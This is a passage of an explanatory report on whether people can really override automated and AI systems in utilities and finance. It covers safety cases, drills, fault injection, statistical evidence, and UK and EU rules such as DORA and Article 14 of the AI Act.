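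Regulators limit how much protection a company can claim from human action. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten. A company that takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps reviewing them, may be able to claim a failure rate of one in 100 at best. HSE also cites industry guidance that a safety alarm should be independent of the control system and stay in view while it is active, and that the operator should have written instructions for a simple response that is always the same.

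HSE's guidance for its inspectors, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, applies a stricter standard, IEC 61511, when a company claims more than a tenfold reduction in risk. The sensor, alarm, operator and valve then count together as a safety instrumented system. IEC 61511 also limits the risk reduction a company can claim for a plant's ordinary control system, including operators' actions, to less than tenfold. According to the Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), HSE's research arm, the standard gives little or no help with including human factors in the analysis.

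Equipment failures use up part of the credit too. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* calculates that the hardware behind an alarm fails 4.5 percent of the time in one example with ordinary control equipment, and 2.4 percent of the time with equipment rated for safety. With the ordinary equipment, the operator may fail only about 6 percent of the time if the whole chain is to fail no more than one time in ten:

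1 − 0.955 × 0.942 = 0.10

Even a perfect operator couldn't reach one in 100 with either set of equipment.

The one-in-ten figure is a convention, so a company still has to check that it suits the task. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool that does this by estimating how long an operator needs to decide and act. The figure suits an operator who hears one clear alarm and closes one valve, but it would be far too generous for someone who has to diagnose an unfamiliar fault, as the NATS engineers did for over four hours in August 2023.

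Other companies, by contrast, give no credit for human responses. Process Improvement Institute's *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2026) reports that many organisations are prejudiced against counting a human response as a safeguard, or don't trust their own teams to judge when one is suitable. The industry's reference books allow it as one layer of protection, but leave the choice to the people who review the hazards. The seemingly cautious choice to give no credit can reduce safety if managers then see no reason to pay for training and drills.

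### A safety case for the water company

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The water company's claim might be that its staff can stop the pump program before the tank floods the electrical room, and keep the town supplied afterwards. This claim has five parts, and each needs its own evidence:

| Part of the claim | Evidence | What the evidence might miss |
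|---|---|---|
| The fault is visible | Engineers freeze the main sensor's reading, and an alarm from a second sensor sounds within a minute | Both sensors use the same power supply |
| There is time | In drills, staff close the valve well within 10 minutes | Only the most experienced team took part |
| The person has authority | The manager has signed a standing permission | The night shift has never heard of it |
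| The control works | Staff close the valve every month | They test it when little water is flowing |
| The fallback carries the load | Engineers run the pumps by hand for a day | The day was mild and demand was low |

The last part is the weakest here, because the engineers can supply only 70,000 of the 100,000 homes by hand. The company can add a plan for cutting demand, or narrow its claim to nights when the town needs less water. Either would be more honest than claiming that staff can always take over.

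A safety case can also end up defending a decision the company has already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The third column of the table is a partial remedy, because filling it in requires looking for ways the case could be wrong. Ideally, an outsider would fill it in.

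### Testing people and equipment

In fault injection, engineers cause a fault on purpose and watch what happens. FirstEnergy could have switched off its alarm software on a quiet afternoon, with a second team watching the grid, to see whether its operators noticed. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise testing AI on separate equipment first, then on more realistic systems with real hardware attached, and only then in live operation. Netflix went further and built a program that shut down its own servers at random during working hours, so that engineers would find weaknesses while at their desks, but a grid operator can't take that risk with its substations.

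Some drills should be unannounced, because staff who know the date will watch the screen and notice the fault unusually quickly. An unannounced drill on a bank holiday would probably have shown NATS how long its on-call specialist needed to reach the site. Somebody has to be ready to end the drill if a real emergency begins. If unannounced drills are too frequent, staff learn to assume that every alarm is a drill.

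Running a system by hand from time to time tests the fallback and keeps skills fresh. If each of the water company's ten engineers runs the pumps by hand for four hours every three months, working in pairs, the program is off for 80 hours a year, or less than 1 percent of the time. The company can start on mild nights but should move to busier ones as the engineers improve, because staff are most likely to struggle when demand is high.

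The most convincing test of a backup site is to run the real service from it for a week and then switch back. An organisation that regularly alternates between its two sites always knows that the second one worked recently. A planned switch on a quiet Sunday may cause an outage, but it does much less harm than a failed switch in an emergency. Switching back also needs to be tested, with the exact software and realistic volumes of data. RBS had tested going back to its old scheduler in 2012, but the test used neither the exact software nor realistic volumes.

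Sector-wide exercises can reveal problems that no company can find alone. UK financial regulators and firms rehearse a major disruption together in SIMEX, and North American electricity companies do so every two years in GridEx. Suppose ten water companies each plan to call the same contractor if their software fails, and the contractor has three specialists. Each company could pass its own drill, but a joint drill would show that seven of them would get no help. Sector-wide exercises largely simulate the disruption, though, so they test communication and decisions better than they test equipment.

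### What to measure

A few successful drills are weak evidence that an override will work. An engineer who fails half the time has a one in eight chance of passing three drills in a row. To be 95 percent confident that its staff fail no more than one time in ten, a company needs 29 drills without a failure, because 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. At one drill a month, that takes almost two and a half years.

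To support a claimed failure rate of one in 100, a company would need 299 drills without a failure, or about 25 years of monthly drills. By then its staff and software would have changed. This is a strong argument for HSE's limits, since hardly any company could prove a lower rate even if its operators achieved one.

The spread of intervention times matters more than the average. Suppose two teams each do ten drills on a fault that floods the station after 10 minutes:

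Team A (minutes): 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9

Team B (minutes): 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 12, 23

Both teams average 8 minutes, and team B is usually faster, but it would have let the station flood in two drills. Those two slow drills are the ones to investigate. Perhaps the duty manager was hard to reach, or the engineer blamed the wrong sensor. If a team never finds the fault, the company should record the drill as a failure instead of leaving it out of the average.

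The company should measure manual throughput, the amount of work people can do by hand, after twelve hours as well as after one. During the measurement, staff also have to do the other jobs they would have in a real failure, such as answering the telephone.

A shift can be badly prepared even if a respectable share of staff have practised recently. If six of the ten engineers have run the pumps by hand in the past six months, and two are chosen at random for a shift, the chance that both have recent practice is one in three (6/10 × 5/9), and the chance that neither has is 13 percent. The company can improve on this without extra training by putting at least one engineer with recent practice on every shift.

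Time to restore should run from the start of the fault until customers have normal service again. Measuring only until the software restarts would leave out the backlog, which accounted for most of the AWS outage of October 2025. HSE also suggests monitoring how many alarms operators receive, how quickly they respond, their workload and what they think of the system. Operators' opinions are easy to collect, and operators may point out a useless alarm long before a drill reveals it.

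### What the rules ask for

UK banks, insurers and some other financial firms must set an impact tolerance for each important service. This is the most disruption they consider tolerable, usually expressed as a length of time. Since 31 March 2025, they have had to be able to stay within these limits in severe but plausible scenarios, and they must test whether they can. A bank might decide, for example, that no customer should lose access to wages for more than a day, a limit Ulster Bank would have exceeded many times over in 2012.

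This kind of rule is sensible because it concerns the service people receive, and a firm can't meet it with a stop button alone. But each firm sets its own tolerances, and the public generally doesn't see the test results. Also, a program that runs smoothly while making wrong decisions may not count as a disruption.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to most financial firms since 17 January 2025. They must test their continuity and recovery plans at least once a year, and the tests must include switching to backup systems. Firms that authorities select must also let testers attack their live systems, normally every three years. DORA has stricter rules than the UK on how to test, but it too is mainly about keeping computer systems running. It doesn't cover the central banks' own payment systems, such as T2.

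Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the Act doesn't prohibit fully automated operation. Where relevant, the Act calls for built-in constraints that the system can't override, and for overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

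Under the Act, high-risk AI includes safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The recitals describe these components as protecting the infrastructure without being necessary for it to function. By that description, an AI monitor that shuts the inlet valve would probably count as a safety component, but the program that schedules the pumps might not, even though it is the one engineers need to override every day.

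Organisations also have longer to comply than the Act first allowed. The start date for critical infrastructure moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028. The amending law, which the European Union published in July 2026, exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market or in use by the start date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private water company could therefore install a system in November 2027, never redesign it, and never have to comply with Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

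Article 14 doesn't specify how quickly people must be able to intervene or how often they must practise. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on this group of requirements, and these could supply the missing details. Technical standards may also help. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 specification, covers how control passes from a system to a person and how to verify that the handover works.

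The December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC on AI in plants and utilities tells operators to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems and to plan how they would bypass or replace an AI that fails. It also suggests training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or their own senses.

The guidance is voluntary and doesn't set a standard for drills. In its fictional example, a company uses AI to predict generator failures and aims to cut downtime by 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent. The company has no target for how well its maintenance team would cope without the AI, so a real company that copied the example could meet every target even if its staff forgot how to inspect a generator.

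### An overseer on paper

Critics object that an organisation can satisfy a rule on human oversight by naming a person, without reducing the risk. The EDPS cites a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. Investigators also found that Uber's system did too little to make sure she was paying attention. A paperwork check would probably have found nothing wrong, since the car had a human overseer who could brake.

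Naming an overseer can even raise the risk. Suppose the water company spends less on its monitor because an engineer is watching too, and the monitor now misses one fault in 20. If the engineer fails half the time:

1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 floods a year

With the original monitor and nobody watching, there would have been an average of 0.01 floods a year. A flood is two and a half times as likely under the company's new arrangement, even though it includes a person.

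Drills with measured results would probably expose this for faults like the stuck sensor, where everyone agrees what the engineer should have done. An engineer who fails half the time would fail about 15 of 29 drills, and nobody could present that as effective oversight.

Drills are harder to arrange for officials who review decisions about people, but an agency can mix test cases with known answers into their ordinary work. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. If a reviewer sees 100 test cases in which the algorithm is wrong and corrects 60, the true rate at which she corrects errors is probably between 50 and 70 percent. The agency also needs test cases in which the algorithm is right, to measure how often she replaces a correct decision with a wrong one.

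Such a test would also reveal when staff lack the authority to correct errors. An Australian aged care assessor might spot every wrong funding level but correct none because the rules forbid it. But the agency needs test cases on which experts agree, so the method works poorly when people disagree about what decision is fair. The agency also has to keep the test cases from affecting anyone's benefits.

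Companies can also make drills easy by announcing the date, picking their best team and choosing a fault that everybody has practised. A regulator could prevent much of this by choosing the fault and the date itself, and by asking for the individual results as well as a certificate. Agencies would then have the kind of evidence that Green wants from them before they rely on human oversight. Even well-run drills cover only the faults that somebody thought of, so staff should also rehearse what to do when the software stops and nobody knows why.

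### When the supplier holds the evidence

An operator may not be able to test a system fully if another company runs it. The supplier may hold the logs, employ the only people who understand the software, and change a model without telling its customers. Thapa and colleagues observe that much security research assumes transparent models and controlled test environments, but infrastructure operators work with black boxes they can't switch off for testing.

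Operators can fix some of this in their contracts with suppliers. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to keep control over when AI features are on, and to ask whether the product can work without a constant connection to the supplier. The supplier should also tell customers when it finds signs that the AI may give bad advice or take the wrong action. DORA requires financial firms' contracts for important services to include rights to inspect and audit the supplier. ESMA holds trading firms responsible for algorithms they buy, so a firm that can't get such terms should consider carefully whether to buy the product.

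A small water company may have little bargaining power with a large software supplier, but it can collect some evidence without the supplier's help. It can record everything that goes into the program and every command that comes out, so it doesn't have to rely on the supplier's account after a failure. It can disconnect the supplier for an hour on a quiet night and see which functions stop. It can call the supplier's emergency number at three in the morning during a drill and time how long it takes to reach someone who knows the system. The manufacturer helped NATS quickly once it joined the call, so this may be one of the most useful times a company can measure.

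If a supplier changes its model every month and the company using it tests its override once a year, 11 of the year's 12 versions go untested. Repeating the full set of drills each month would be too expensive. The company could instead run a short test on every update, such as freezing the sensor and checking the alarm, and save the full drills for larger changes. The supplier would need to announce each update in advance and let the company keep the old version until the new one passes.
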